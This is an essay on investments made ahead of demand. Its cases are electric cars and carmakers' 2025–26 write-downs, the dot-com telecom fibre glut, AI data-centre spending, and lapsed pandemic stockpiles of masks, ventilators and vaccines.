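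Hybrids then helped electric cars in return. According to Resources, the magazine of the research institute Resources for the Future, hybrids stimulated advances in batteries and electric drive systems between 2005 and 2017, and the programme eventually spurred innovation. The programme also helped Tesla more directly, because Tesla sold other carmakers the credits it earned for its electric cars. Tesla's first quarterly profit, in 2013, depended on those sales.

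The rule probably deserves more credit for hybrids, drive systems and Tesla's survival than for the battery. Companies first developed lithium-ion batteries for cameras, phones and laptops, and would have improved them without California's help. The institute reached its verdict in 2007, a few years before most of the benefits were visible. Still, the benefits came mainly from a rule that the board had repeatedly weakened. If the board had enforced the original quotas, carmakers would have had to sell tens of thousands of poor cars or pay the fines.

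### Better Place

The private company Better Place, founded in 2007 by the Israeli entrepreneur Shai Agassi, tried to solve the battery problem in a different way. It raised about $850 million to build a network of stations that would replace a car's flat battery with a charged one in about five minutes. Drivers would own the car but pay a subscription for the battery, so they would not have to buy it or worry about its lifespan.

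Better Place's plan needed many car models with batteries that its stations could remove, but only Renault supplied one. The company put fewer than 1,500 cars on the road, mostly in Israel and Denmark, before it went into liquidation in May 2013. Investors had put in more than $550,000 per car.

Better timing might not have saved Better Place, which was poorly managed and spent heavily on expansion. The idea itself had some promise. The Chinese carmaker NIO later built thousands of battery-swapping stations, though it lost money for years as it did. NIO designed its own cars to fit the stations, whereas Better Place had to persuade carmakers to design theirs to fit.

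### The write-downs of 2025 and 2026

By the 2020s batteries were good enough for most everyday driving. GM's Chevrolet Bolt, which had gone on sale at $37,500, could travel 238 miles on a charge. In 2021 The Day reported that GM planned to launch more than 30 electric vehicles by the end of 2025, and that Ford had stopped taking reservations for its electric pickup after 200,000. As in 1994, early interest was a poor predictor of sales. Ford later decided to replace that pickup with a hybrid.

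Five carmakers had announced about $72 billion in losses on their electric plans by March 2026, according to Jalopnik's *EV Restructuring Has Cost Automakers Over $70 Billion So Far* (2026).

| Company | Announced loss, in billions of dollars | One of the changes |
|---|---|---|
| Stellantis | 26.5 | Cancelled its all-electric Ram pickup |
| Ford | 19.5 | Cancelled a new electric truck and van |
| Honda | 15.7 | Cancelled three electric models for North America |
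| General Motors | 6.0 | Switched a planned electric-car factory to petrol vehicles |
| Porsche | 4.5 | Added petrol versions to a planned electric sports-car range |

Most of these losses are write-downs, in which a company lowers the value of factories, designs and other assets in its accounts. Much of the money had already been spent, but some cash payments were still to come. The total also includes some unrelated costs. Stellantis (2026), the owner of Jeep, Fiat and Peugeot, reported charges of €22.2 billion, of which €5.4 billion was for warranty repairs, job cuts and similar items. Without these, the five-company total is about $66 billion. Honda's figure is the most it expects to lose, including costs in later years.

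Stellantis's chief executive, Antonio Filosa, said that the charges largely reflected "the cost of over-estimating the pace of the energy transition". He was describing an error about how quickly people would switch to electric cars, not whether they eventually would. He also blamed poor management from before he took over in 2025. A new chief executive has an incentive to blame the last one, but Stellantis did have other problems. Columbia Gorge News reported that its profit had fallen by 70% in 2024 amid disputes over its high prices.

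The US government ended a tax credit of up to $7,500 for electric car buyers at the end of September 2025, and also loosened its fuel-economy rules. Electric cars fell from 9.9% of new US registrations in December 2024 to 5.3% a year later. In January 2026 their share was 5.1%, down from 8.3% in January 2025. These figures probably exaggerate the lasting effect, because many people hurried to buy before the credit expired.

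The lost subsidy therefore explains much of the fall from about 10% to 5%, but it doesn't explain why sales had reached only 10% while the subsidy was in place. Honda, for instance, had planned for battery cars to make up a fifth of its worldwide sales by 2030, a target it dropped in May 2026 (Quartz, 2026). Companies that had built factories for rapid growth would have had too much capacity even if the credit had continued, though they would have lost less. The accounts aren't detailed enough to divide the losses more exactly between policy and weak demand. Stellantis, for example, put €14.7 billion under a single heading that covers both customers' preferences and changes in US emission rules.

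The technology was a much smaller problem than in the 1990s. About half of the new cars sold in China in 2025 were electric or plug-in hybrids, so carmakers could build electric cars that many people wanted. But American buyers lacked a wide choice of cheap electric cars, and high tariffs kept Chinese models out.

Government support had also been a complement to electric cars, and it could disappear after an election. Honda (2026) says it had moved towards electric cars partly because of an earlier US policy to speed up the transition. A company that builds a factory because of a subsidy is forecasting politics as well as technology. What American drivers buy in the coming decades will show whether the American investments were premature or simply mistaken.

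### Toyota and the Chinese carmakers

Toyota moved into battery cars more slowly than its rivals and suffered less from the American reversal. In 2025 it sold about 10.5 million Toyota and Lexus vehicles, more than any other carmaker. About 200,000 of them, or 2%, ran on batteries alone, and more than 4 million were hybrids.

Toyota succeeded by developing hybrids. Its first, the Prius, went on sale in Japan in December 1997, when the EV1 was a year old. According to Eisler, Toyota and its supplier Matsushita built the battery from small cells that Matsushita already made for consumer electronics. If the Prius had failed, Matsushita could have kept selling the cells to its other customers. The work still took years. When batteries failed without warning, engineers traced many of the faults to metal dust and lint at the factory, and Toyota had to introduce much stricter controls. Like the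 pilot in Tewari's model, the hybrid built up skills at a limited cost, but unlike the pilot it became a profitable product.

BYD, China's largest maker of electric cars, took the opposite approach and stopped making purely petrol cars in 2022. It sold about 4.6 million vehicles in 2025. Nearly 2.3 million of them ran on batteries alone, which was more than Tesla sold and more than ten times Toyota's sales of battery-only cars. BYD began as a maker of phone batteries, so it could develop the component that GM had needed from Ovonic. It also had years of government subsidies and a large home market.

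BYD succeeded, but many other Chinese companies that started early did not survive. WM Motor, once one of China's best-known electric-car start-ups, filed for bankruptcy in 2023. BYD's results alone are therefore a poor guide to how well early entry paid, and they leave out the public money spent on the industry. Toyota's results are also incomplete, because they don't yet show what its slow start will cost if battery cars take over in its main markets.

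A company can be too early in one country and too late in another, as Honda was with electric cars. It cancelled its American electric models because demand had fallen, and said in the same announcement that it expected to write down its investments in China, where newer companies were developing electric cars faster and offering better value. Honda also said that putting more resources into electric cars had made its products less competitive elsewhere in Asia.

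## Debts due before demand arrives: the telecom networks of the dot-com years

Carmakers that expanded too fast in the 2020s could not find enough buyers for their electric cars. The companies that built long-distance internet networks in the late 1990s had a working product, and internet traffic roughly doubled every year. Most of these companies still went bankrupt, because the industry had borrowed and built for traffic that would grow about twelvefold a year.

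### The 100-day doubling

The forecast came from WorldCom, a telephone company whose subsidiary UUNet ran one of the largest internet backbones (the long-distance links between cities). Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) traces it to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. In April 1998 a US Department of Commerce report, *The Emerging Digital Economy*, stated that internet traffic "has been doubling every 100 days", and after that bankers and journalists could cite the government. TaoSecurity's *Words Matter* (2003) points out that the report's footnote for this claim cited a telephone interview with someone at the market-research firm JD Power.

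The claim had been true in 1995 and 1996, when the web was spreading and US backbone traffic grew about a hundredfold in two years. But Andrew Odlyzko and Kerry Coffman, researchers at AT&T, estimated that from 1997 traffic only roughly doubled each year, as it had in the early 1990s. They published this estimate in 1998, before most of the construction.

Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that anyone could have checked the claim about traffic growth with a little arithmetic. The US backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had then doubled every three months, the rate many executives cited, by the end of 2000 it would have equaled 500 million people each receiving 1.5 million bits per second, day and night. Most users had modems with a top speed of 28,000 bits per second or less, and they were online for less than an hour a day.

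Odlyzko's figures are rough, because most companies kept their traffic secret and he counts any growth between 70% and 150% a year as a doubling. The consulting firm RHK put growth at about 200% a year, but that was still far below the 1,000% or more that WorldCom's claim implied.

The claim survived partly because people confused traffic with capacity. UUNet was expanding its network very quickly, and when its managers talked about the network's growth, listeners often thought they meant traffic. Odlyzko found the record of a conference where someone asked John Sidgmore, a WorldCom executive, about traffic and he answered about capacity, apparently without either of them noticing. Earlier reports had named UUNet's chief scientist, Mike O'Dell, as the source of the claim, but by the end of 2000 even he was writing that traffic doubled once a year, according to Odlyzko (2010).

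Many engineers at large networks had known for years that the claim was false. In correspondence that Odlyzko summarized in 2010, some said they had kept quiet out of loyalty to colleagues, and others said the claim helped them win money for equipment. When Odlyzko told managers of AT&T's internet service that internet traffic was only doubling each year, many seemed disappointed. Their own traffic was growing fourfold a year, so they were gaining market share, but the belief that they were losing it had been a good argument for a bigger budget.

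Investors also heard that new capacity would create its own demand. Jack Grubman, an analyst at the investment bank Salomon Smith Barney, compared bandwidth to an attic, which always fills up. Odlyzko tested this idea on the link between the Swiss university network and the United States. The Swiss tripled the link's capacity at the end of 1998, when it was badly congested, and increased it almost fivefold in 2000. Traffic growth rose briefly after the first expansion and then returned to its usual pace, which averaged 88% a year over almost five years. This was only one academic network, but congestion had been holding its users back, so extra capacity should have had a large effect there.

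### Five hundred times the capacity

From the end of 1997 to the end of 2001, American carriers increased their miles of long-distance fibre about fivefold. Over the same period, engineers learned to raise the capacity of a single fibre about 100-fold by sending many more colours of light down it, each carrying its own data. Potential capacity therefore rose about 500-fold. Demand rose about fourfold, according to Odlyzko's *Measurements and Mismeasurements and the Dynamics of Data Traffic Growth*.

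Demand grew only fourfold, although internet traffic grew about 16-fold, because the internet was still a small part of the network. The first two columns of figures below are Odlyzko's, and the last is calculated from them to show the result after four years.

| Use of the network | Share of bandwidth, end of 1997 | Growth per year | Size after four years (1997 total = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet | 10% | 100% | 160 |
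| Companies' private data links | 45% | 40% | 173 |
| Voice calls | 45% | 10% | 66 |
| Total | 100% | | 399 |

If internet traffic had really doubled every 100 days, it would have grown about 25,000-fold between 1997 and 2001 and needed some 2,500 times the whole network of 1997, so even a 500-fold expansion would have been too small. The carriers' plans made sense to anyone who believed the forecast. At the actual growth rate, better equipment on the existing fibre could have met the demand of 2001 about 25 times over.

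An example shows how the error affected borrowers. If capacity rises 500-fold while demand rises fourfold, capacity is 125 times too large, and demand must double about seven times to fill it. Suppose a carrier has borrowed $1 billion at 12% interest and can repay nothing until its network is full. If it expects demand to double every 100 days, it expects to fill the network in less than two years and owe $1.24 billion by then. If demand doubles only once a year, filling the network takes seven years and the debt grows to $2.21 billion.

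How long the network would take to fill depends heavily on the growth rate. At RHK's figure of 200% a year, it would take about four and a half years. Vint Cerf, an internet pioneer who worked at WorldCom, thought growth might fall to 40% in 2003, and at that rate it would take fourteen years.

Even filling the network might not have saved the carrier, because prices were collapsing. They fell by an average of 65% in each of the two years to September 2002, according to Dreazen's Wall Street Journal article *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut*. If a carrier's traffic doubles each year while its prices fall by 65%, its revenue falls by 30% a year.

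The example simplifies by assuming that the network was exactly the right size in 1997 and that all demand doubled every year. At the growth rates in the table, demand would instead take about eight years to fill the surplus.

Its most important simplification is to count capacity that nobody had switched on. A fibre carries nothing until its owner "lights" it by attaching lasers and electronics. Because this equipment is expensive, carriers added it in stages. The research firm TeleGeography estimated that about 10% of fibres carried traffic, and that carriers used only 10% of the available channels on those. Dreazen reports a different TeleGeography estimate, that 2.7% of installed fibre was in use. An RHK analyst instead compared traffic with fully equipped capacity and found that traffic used 5% to 15% of it. By that measure, capacity was roughly 7 to 20 times traffic, a gap of three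 to four doublings, and networks need part of the surplus for breakdowns and busy hours.

Most of the cost of a cable is in digging the trench and getting the right to cross the land, so a carrier that has opened a trench can put in hundreds of fibres for little more money. The carriers therefore did not spend 125 times too much. Deseret News' *Is glut killing fiber-optic firms?* reported in February 2002 that some analysts doubted there was a glut, because most routes between major cities were filling up.

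*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001* (Hogendorn, 2004) defends the builders more carefully. By 2001 there were 19 national networks, but many of their owners had mostly swapped or leased space on one another's routes. Most of the new construction came from AT&T and WorldCom, which already had national networks, and from three newcomers, Qwest, Level 3 and Williams. Hogendorn concludes that the companies overdid the swaps and leases but not the building. However, he counted miles of route, not fibres or debts. Three new trenches across the country may have been reasonable, but their owners still had to compete with every company that had leased space in them.

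### Who went bankrupt

Michael Powell, who chaired the US telecom regulator, told the Senate in July 2002 that nearly 500,000 Americans in the industry had lost their jobs and its companies had lost about $2 trillion in market value in two years (Powell, 2002, *Financial Turmoil in the Telecommunications Marketplace*). By some estimates the industry owed nearly $1 trillion. May (2002), in *A Revolution That Has Yet to Occur*, counted more than 60 bankruptcies in the same two years. Noam (2006), in *Fundamental instability*, puts the worldwide fall in share values at $4 trillion, but American job losses at a little over 180,000, much lower than Powell's figure.

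The lost market value overstates the waste because much of it was only inflated share prices. Odlyzko's estimate of spending on unnecessary networks is a better measure of the waste. He estimates that companies spent $150 billion on them in the United States and $50 billion elsewhere. The total, not adjusted for inflation, is nearly three times the carmakers' recent losses on their electric plans.

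The traffic forecast was only one cause of this. WorldCom also had more than $7.4 billion in accounting irregularities. Couper, Hejkal and Wolman (2003) argue in *Boom and Bust in Telecommunications* that the boom and bust make sense only in the context of changes in technology and regulation. One such change was a 1996 law that opened the industry to many new competitors. Noam thinks such crashes will recur because a network costs a great deal to build but almost nothing to use, so every company wants to be the biggest, and a company short of cash will sell capacity at nearly any price.

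Global Crossing forecast traffic correctly but still went bankrupt, partly because its rivals expected too much growth. It laid the first transatlantic cable not owned by a group of established telephone companies, and its business plan correctly assumed that demand would double every year. In *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble*, an online discussion among network engineers, Odlyzko explains that the company had expected rivals to struggle to obtain undersea fibre, ships and permits. He learned this while advising on lawsuits after the crash. Many competitors, who believed demand would grow much faster, obtained all three and built their own cables. Global Crossing had also expanded expensively on land, and it later manipulated its accounts.

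Level 3 survived, though its shares lost more than 95% of their value. Investors led by Warren Buffett put in $500 million, and the company began buying weaker rivals, becoming the second owner of networks they had built.

### What the second owners bought

Between 2000 and 2004, foreign buyers paid about $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar, for international networks in which American owners had invested some $30 billion, according to an OECD economist quoted by the Taipei Times (2004). A company controlled by Singapore's government rescued Global Crossing, with its $10 billion network, for $250 million. When the European carrier KPNQwest collapsed, several European companies bought part of its network, valued at $1.3 billion, for about $50 million.

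Like the café's second owner, these buyers could charge low prices and still make a profit. So could bankrupt companies that shed their debts and reopened. The low prices helped customers but hurt competitors that were still paying their debts, so a failed network that still had value could help bankrupt another.

The networks' parts aged at very different rates. A carrier that leased a transatlantic link and saw its traffic double every year would need almost ten times as much capacity after three years, and would then have little use for the old link. Odlyzko concluded that the industry's usual 25-year cable contracts were useful for about three years. In 2002 operators shut down the first transatlantic fibre cable because a single colour of light on a new cable could carry almost 18 times as much data as the entire old cable.

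Much of the fibre laid around 2000 probably never carried any traffic. Odlyzko has the impression, from talking to people in the industry, that better fibre came on the market before carriers needed the old kind. But carriers had often buried four protective conduits and put fibre in only one. When they needed more capacity, some blew the new fibre through the empty conduits. An empty conduit has option value because it does not commit its owner to a particular type of fibre. It also saves the owner from digging again, which is the expensive part.

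The evidence on what happened to the fibre is thin. Odlyzko asked for solid data from even one large carrier, but the engineers who replied mostly offered anecdotes. One knew of a city that was abandoning its old fibre to install better cable. Another thought old fibre might be unsuitable for the fastest long-distance links but fine within a city. A third wrote that most of the standard fibre should still work, and that a federal programme had used early public fibre to connect schools, police stations and fire stations from 2009.

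Internet users gained from cheap long-distance capacity. Odlyzko calculated that, at 2002 prices, carrying a broadband customer's data across the backbone would cost about $3 a month, even if the customer used twice the average amount. But most homes still lacked a fast connection to the backbone, which limited what people could do with the surplus in the first few years, just as the battery had limited electric cars. Lower prices were also partly a transfer from investors to customers. Society as a whole gained only where building early saved work later, as it did with the conduits, or let people use the internet in new ways sooner.

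Something similar happened in online grocery shopping. Webvan began delivering groceries around San Francisco in 1999 and signed a contract worth about $1 billion for 26 automated warehouses across the United States. It closed in July 2001, after losing more than $800 million. Online grocery delivery later became common, but much of it grew without such warehouses. Instacart, founded in 2012, sent people to collect orders from existing supermarkets, so it could enter a city without building there first. Britain's Tesco was already delivering from its own shops while Webvan was failing, which suggests that Webvan's problem was its fixed costs as much as its timing. Some of Webvan's knowledge survived through Mick Mountz, a former employee who founded the warehouse-robot company Kiva Systems. Amazon bought Kiva in 2012 for $775 million.

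### AI data centres in 2026

In 2026, technology companies are again building ahead of their revenue, partly with borrowed money, this time to run AI. As in the 1990s, the builders and their suppliers benefit when others believe in very fast growth, and several companies are racing to serve the same expected customers. If better software lets one chip do the work of ten, companies may need fewer chips than they ordered, just as carriers needed less fibre once each strand could carry more. Cheaper computing may also lead people to use much more of it, but the Swiss network shows that such growth can take longer than lenders expect.

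Builders have put most AI chips to work soon after installing them, provided they could get enough electricity, whereas most of the fibre went unused. Some of the largest builders also have very profitable older businesses, so they could survive a few bad years that would have bankrupted a new telecom company.

Chips lose value much faster than conduits. Large cloud companies have typically written off their servers over five or six years. Suppose the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year and a chip works for five years. The chip then earns 36% of its lifetime income in the first year, and the owner loses that share if customers arrive a year late. The same delay costs the owner of an empty conduit that lasts for decades little more than a year's interest.

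After seven years, the time it took to fill the network in the earlier example, the same computing would sell for about 8% of its original price. That might not cover the electricity to run the old chips. A second owner would mainly be buying the building, the cooling system and the connection to the power grid. These are the closest equivalent to the conduits, though newer chips may need more power and different cooling.

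In the first year or two, chips may be easier to sell than a telecom network, because the owner can move them to another site or rent them out for other work. A glut of chips would also end sooner, because they have a short life. Odlyzko expected the surplus of telecom electronics to cause less lasting trouble than the surplus of fibre, partly because the electronics would soon be obsolete. Surviving AI companies would not face a decade of cheap second-hand capacity, as long as builders stopped buying new chips. But a lender who took the chips as security would need to be repaid within a few years.

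## Expiry and unpaid upkeep: pandemic stockpiles that lapsed

An empty telecom conduit can stay usable for decades, but most N95 masks (close-fitting masks that filter out about 95% of airborne particles) last about five years. Governments that correctly expected a pandemic bought masks, ventilators and vaccines years ahead. By the time it came, they had used up or given away much of this stock, and some of the rest no longer worked.

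### The masks of 2006

The Strategic National Stockpile is the US government's reserve of drugs, vaccines and medical equipment. It dates from 1999, when the main worry was a chemical or biological attack, and later expanded to cover pandemics. In 2006, the stockpile used emergency pandemic flu money to buy 104 million N95 respirators and 52 million simpler face masks, according to *Personal Protective Equipment Supply Chain* (Patel, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2017).

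The purchase was well timed. The H1N1 swine flu pandemic began in April 2009, and the government sent hospitals three-quarters of the stockpile's N95s before they expired. Hospitals had also ordered so many masks that suppliers faced a backlog of two to three years. If the government had waited until the pandemic to order, it would have had little to send.

But the government did not replace most of the masks, and by the end of 2019 it had about an eighth as many as it had bought in 2006. The exact count was 12.6 million, according to GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2022). (The Government Accountability Office, or GAO, audits federal agencies for Congress.)

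Other published counts differ. In March 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) said it had about 12 million N95s and another 5 million that had expired (The Press Democrat, *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished*). One of its officials had mistakenly told the Senate it had 35 million. Biesecker's (2020) *U.S. federal stockpile of medical protective gear is almost empty* gives about 13 million, which is GAO's figure rounded up.

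The figures for 2009 conflict. Three-quarters of 104 million masks is 78 million, but Domestic Preparedness puts the number sent out at 85.1 million. Either way, roughly 20 to 25 million of the original masks should have remained, and they would have expired in about 2011. Officials told GAO that most of the protective equipment they held before COVID-19 was bought in response to the 2009 pandemic, so many of the masks that hospitals received in 2020 were probably about ten years old.

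The stockpile sent out about 12 million N95s in three shipments between 11 and 24 March 2020, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned To Respond Effectively* (2023). Patel and colleagues cite an estimate that health workers would need 1.7 to 3.5 billion in a severe flu pandemic.

### Why the government did not buy more

In 2009 the mask manufacturers' trade association urged the government to restock immediately. Its members stood to gain from the sales, but an association of state health officials made the same recommendation a year later in a federally funded report.

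ProPublica traces the shortage to the budget fights that followed. For 2012, the Obama administration requested $655 million for the stockpile, and Congress provided $534 million, 10% less than the year before. If Congress had kept funding at its 2010 level until the end of Obama's presidency, the stockpile would have received $321 million more. Denny Rehberg, the Republican who chaired the responsible House subcommittee in 2011, told ProPublica that nobody could have predicted the need. He was asking for a date, which forecasters can't give for a pandemic: "You tell me what's going to happen in 2030 ..."

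The administration's own budget requests were also a cause. The next year it asked for $48 million less than Congress had just provided, and GAO found that in most years since 2009 Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the president requested. Officials told the inspector general that they could not ask for more without taking money from other programmes at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which ran the stockpile until 2018.

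Extra money might not have gone to masks anyway. HHS committed $4.8 billion to stockpile supplies between 2015 and 2021, excluding COVID-19 funds. Nearly three-quarters was for anthrax and smallpox, and only about $6 million, or 0.1%, was for protective equipment. Officials had a sensible reason for this. Governments are almost the only buyers of smallpox drugs, so manufacturers would stop making them without government orders, whereas anyone can buy a mask in normal times.

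That reasoning works for an earthquake or a local anthrax attack, because suppliers can send masks from elsewhere. In a pandemic, hospitals everywhere order masks at once, and countries that make them may stop exporting them. A government exercise called Crimson Contagion exposed this problem in August 2019. HHS sent out its report in January 2020, the month the first Americans fell ill with COVID-19. Most hospitals kept only small supplies of their own, because they too relied on suppliers to deliver quickly.

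The government funded the development and upkeep of emergency medicines from separate budgets, which made upkeep harder to pay for. An HHS agency called BARDA funds companies to develop the medicines and often makes the first purchase. The stockpile must then store each product and replace it when it expires, so every product BARDA successfully develops adds to the stockpile's yearly costs. Officials estimated that they needed $1.8 billion in 2022 to take over BARDA's new products and maintain the existing stock, but they received $845 million. About a third of the stockpile's spending went on storage, staff and other costs besides supplies.

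The experts who reviewed the stock each year also did not meet from 2018 to 2020, during a reorganisation, so officials based their purchases on a 2016 review. New reviews might not have helped much, because the same group had prepared the last strategic plan before the pandemic, and that plan listed no purchases of protective equipment.

Australia's stockpile shrank in a similar way, from 40 million masks in 2009 to 12 million in January 2020, according to *At the Epicenter of COVID-19*. American politics therefore can't be the whole explanation.

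By a rough calculation, the US government could easily have afforded to replace the masks it had used. California budgeted about $50 million for 50 million masks in 2006, or $1 each. At that price, keeping 100 million masks and replacing a fifth of them each year would cost $20 million a year before storage, about 3% of a stockpile budget of roughly $600 million. Keeping enough masks for a severe pandemic would cost $340 million to $700 million a year, which ranges from more than half of that budget to more than all of it.

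A stock of 100 million N95s would have met only 3–6% of the need in a severe pandemic, so hospitals would still have run short in 2020, but they would have had more time. HHS placed its first bulk order for N95s on 12 March, and Biesecker reported that large deliveries would not arrive until the end of April.

### California's mobile hospitals

In May 2006 California's governor, Arnold Schwarzenegger, proposed spending $400 million to prepare for medical emergencies. The California Department of Finance's *Preparing for Natural and Intentional Disasters* (2006) explains that the main worry was H5N1, a bird flu virus that might start to spread between people, but that the same equipment would be useful in other disasters. The state's budget analyst had doubts about the plan, according to California Healthline's *State Analyst Questions Emergency Preparedness Proposal*. California eventually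 bought 2,400 ventilators instead of the roughly 7,200 the governor wanted, along with 50 million N95 masks and three 200-bed mobile hospitals.

EMS1, a news site for ambulance crews, reported a total cost of $214 million at the time, while testimony for a 2009 congressional hearing, *Beyond Readiness*, puts the state's spending since 2004 at more than $170 million. The mobile hospitals were the most visible part of that spending. According to the Los Angeles Times' *State purchases 3 mobile hospitals*, officials showed one to the public at a military base in August 2007, where its 30 tents covered an area the size of a football field.

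By 2011 California had a $26 billion deficit and a new governor, Jerry Brown. The state stopped paying to store and maintain the supplies and the hospitals, which it had never used. This saved at most $5.8 million a year out of a $129 billion budget, according to a newspaper investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020).

The hospitals themselves had cost $18.3 million. California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals* reports that the cuts removed $1.7 million for fresh supplies and workers who could set the hospitals up within three days. Officials then considered longer set-up times, cheaper warehouses, and sending the hospitals to Haiti. They also hoped to extend a deal in which the manufacturer waived its $1 million annual maintenance fee in exchange for the right to rent out two of the three hospitals.

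The state gave most of the supplies to local hospitals, but nobody maintained them and the masks expired. In March 2020 the state still had 21 million expired masks in its own emergency stock, according to CalMatters. It also had 514 ventilators that had been in their boxes since 2011. Governor Gavin Newsom said they "quite literally were not working", and a fuel-cell company began refurbishing several hundred of them.

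Keeping the stock would probably have cost more than $5.8 million a year, a figure that makes the decision look absurd because it is about 3% of what the equipment had cost. The masks reached the end of their shelf life at about the time of the cuts, and replacing 50 million of them every five years would have cost another $10 million a year. Full upkeep would therefore have cost about $16 million a year.

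California could still have justified paying $16 million a year to maintain the stock. Pandemics began in 1918, 1957, 1968, 2009 and 2020, or about once every 25 years. At that rate, the chance of one starting in any given year is about 4%, so the annual expense makes sense if the stock would prevent at least $400 million of harm in a pandemic, or about $10 per Californian. The $200 million already spent is irrelevant because the state could not recover it.

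### The vaccine that ran out before mpox

Jynneos is a vaccine against smallpox and mpox, a related but usually milder disease. The Danish company Bavarian Nordic developed it with more than $1 billion from the US government, which mainly feared that terrorists might release smallpox. The doses lasted only a few years, and about 28 million of those the government bought expired. When mpox began to spread in the United States in May 2022, the stockpile had some 2,400 usable doses, enough for 1,200 people at two doses each.

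Officials had let the stock run down partly on purpose, because they were waiting for a freeze-dried version that would keep much longer. They had also bought vaccine in bulk, which the company stored in Denmark and could put into vials later. They still had more than 100 million doses of an older smallpox vaccine. It contains a live virus that can multiply in the body, which makes it dangerous for people with weak immune systems, and doctors rarely used it against mpox.

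The bulk vaccine was slow to arrive because US regulators had not inspected the company's new filling plant. They approved the plant only in late July 2022, after thousands of Americans had caught mpox. In August they let doctors inject a fifth of the usual dose into the skin, so that each vial could vaccinate more people. An earlier inspection would have cost very little and made the vaccine available sooner.

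The 28 million expired doses are harder to call a mistake. The government had bought them as insurance against a smallpox attack that never came. Waiting for a longer-lasting product was also reasonable, but it took much longer than officials had hoped. The freeze-dried version won US approval in March 2025, almost three years after the outbreak began. A smaller supply of the old version could have covered the gap.

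### Buying too early or failing to maintain

The national stockpile used most of the masks it bought in 2006 within three years, so it did not buy them too early. Its mistake was to buy so few afterwards. California is closer to a case of acting too early, because it spent about $200 million preparing for a pandemic and had few of those supplies left when one came. But California would not have done better by waiting, because a state that delayed its purchases until early 2020 would have been competing with everyone else for masks and ventilators.

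California's decision to stop paying for upkeep also raised the average cost of each year of protection. If the supplies were fully usable only from 2006 to 2011, the state paid about $40 million per year of protection. If it had spent a further $16 million a year from 2011 to 2020, the average over the whole period would have been about $24 million.

Failing to maintain the stockpile was therefore the larger mistake, but the buyers share some of the blame. Although they could not know in 2006 when the next pandemic would come, they could expect at least one recession before it, since pandemics arrive every 25 years or so. California paid for lasting protection but got supplies that expired without upkeep. A government that doubts its successors will pay for upkeep should treat its purchase as five years of protection and decide whether that alone is worth the price.

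Money for stockpiles tends to arrive just after a scare, when upkeep is still years away. It came after the anthrax letters of 2001, during the bird flu alarm of 2006, and after swine flu, Ebola, Zika and COVID-19. HHS committed about $10.6 billion of COVID-19 money to the stockpile in 2020 and 2021, compared with $3.6 billion in ordinary spending from 2015 through 2020. Tom Frieden, a former CDC director, told Congress in May 2020 that such emergency funding is only a temporary fix.

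These bursts of funding are a particular problem for goods that expire. A government that buys all its masks in one year must replace them all at about the same time, and by then the scare has faded. California's replacement costs came due during a budget crisis. People who want to cut the spending can also point to several years in which nobody needed the supplies, although a decade without a pandemic is weak evidence about whether a new virus will appear in the next one.

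The three cases are well known because an outbreak exposed each of them. The government did pay to maintain most of its anthrax and smallpox medicines, which often left less money for other supplies. If terrorists had released anthrax in 2020 and no new coronavirus had appeared, the same spending would have looked wise. It is hard to say how much of it was wrong when no one knows which threat will come first. The case for keeping more masks is clearer, though, because masks are cheap and useful against many diseases.

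### What it costs to stay ready

Patel and colleagues suggest that organisations avoid a sudden replacement bill by buying a fifth of their target stock each year for five years, then replacing the oldest fifth each year. This makes the cost predictable and gives factories steady orders, which helps them keep more capacity. But the stock is incomplete for the first four years, so a buyer who thinks a pandemic is close should buy faster.

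Rotation passes older stock to hospitals, which use it before it expires. The Federation of American Scientists has proposed this for N95 masks. Hospitals could easily absorb the masks, since a stock of 100 million would release 20 million a year, and routine US production is about 1.5 billion a year. But in 2022 the stockpile had no legal power to sell its goods. Hospitals also need particular models, because staff must train with a mask and check that it fits. In 2009, some hospitals received masks that their staff had never used.

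Rotation also costs money. Stockpile officials told GAO that it made sense to pay a supplier to rotate an expensive drug with a short shelf life, but that doing the same for protective equipment would generally cost more than storing it. Replacing a mask that costs a dollar and lasts five years may be cheaper than rotating it. Smallpox drugs cannot be rotated through hospitals at all, because hospitals have no smallpox patients.

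Some hospitals turned to reusable respirators, which need replacing less often, as their stocks from the 2009 pandemic expired, according to Relias Media's *As H1N1 pandemic flu stockpiles expire, hospitals turn to reusables*. Durable equipment still needs upkeep, as California's ventilators showed. By 2022 the national stockpile had about 158,000 ventilators, and HHS expected to pay $111 million a year to store, repair and manage them, or about $700 each. That would have taken 13% of the stockpile's regular budget for the year.

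A government can also pay factories to stay ready. Between 2015 and 2021 HHS committed $1.7 billion, or about $240 million a year, to four anthrax and smallpox products that its experts wanted to keep in production, all made by a single manufacturer. Competition might have reduced the price, but few companies want to enter a market with one main customer. BARDA also helped one manufacturer develop a faster production line for masks.

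Spare capacity is of little use if manufacturers are afraid to use it. In 2009 they could not tell how many of their orders were duplicates that hospitals would later cancel. In March 2020 HHS addressed this fear by promising to buy 500 million N95s over 18 months, even if the virus faded away. Agreeing to such a promise in advance would cost little in years without a pandemic and would save time when one began, but hospitals would still need a stock of masks until production rose.

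The cheapest remedy is to check whether old supplies still work. Federal regulators test samples of some stockpiled medicines and extend their expiry dates if the samples are still good. In March 2020, California offered hospitals some of its 21 million expired masks, after federal officials had said that certain old models were acceptable in a shortage. But extensions only postpone replacement, and officials have to test supplies before an emergency to know which ones they can rely on.

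### The stockpile in 2025 and 2026

By February 2022 the national stockpile had 626 million N95s, about fifty times as many as in December 2019 and twice its target of 300 million. The government had just begun giving 400 million to the public. Masks bought in 2020 and 2021 reach the end of their five-year shelf life in 2025 and 2026, so they are now due for replacement. At $1 each, keeping 300 million in date would cost about $60 million a year, roughly ten times what HHS committed to protective equipment from its ordinary budgets in the seven years to 2021.

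HHS has improved its planning on paper. By January 2025 the HHS Office of Inspector General had closed all six recommendations it made after the pandemic, including those for a strategic plan and annual reviews of the stock. It also marked the funding recommendation as implemented, but that recommendation only asked officials to work towards a larger budget.

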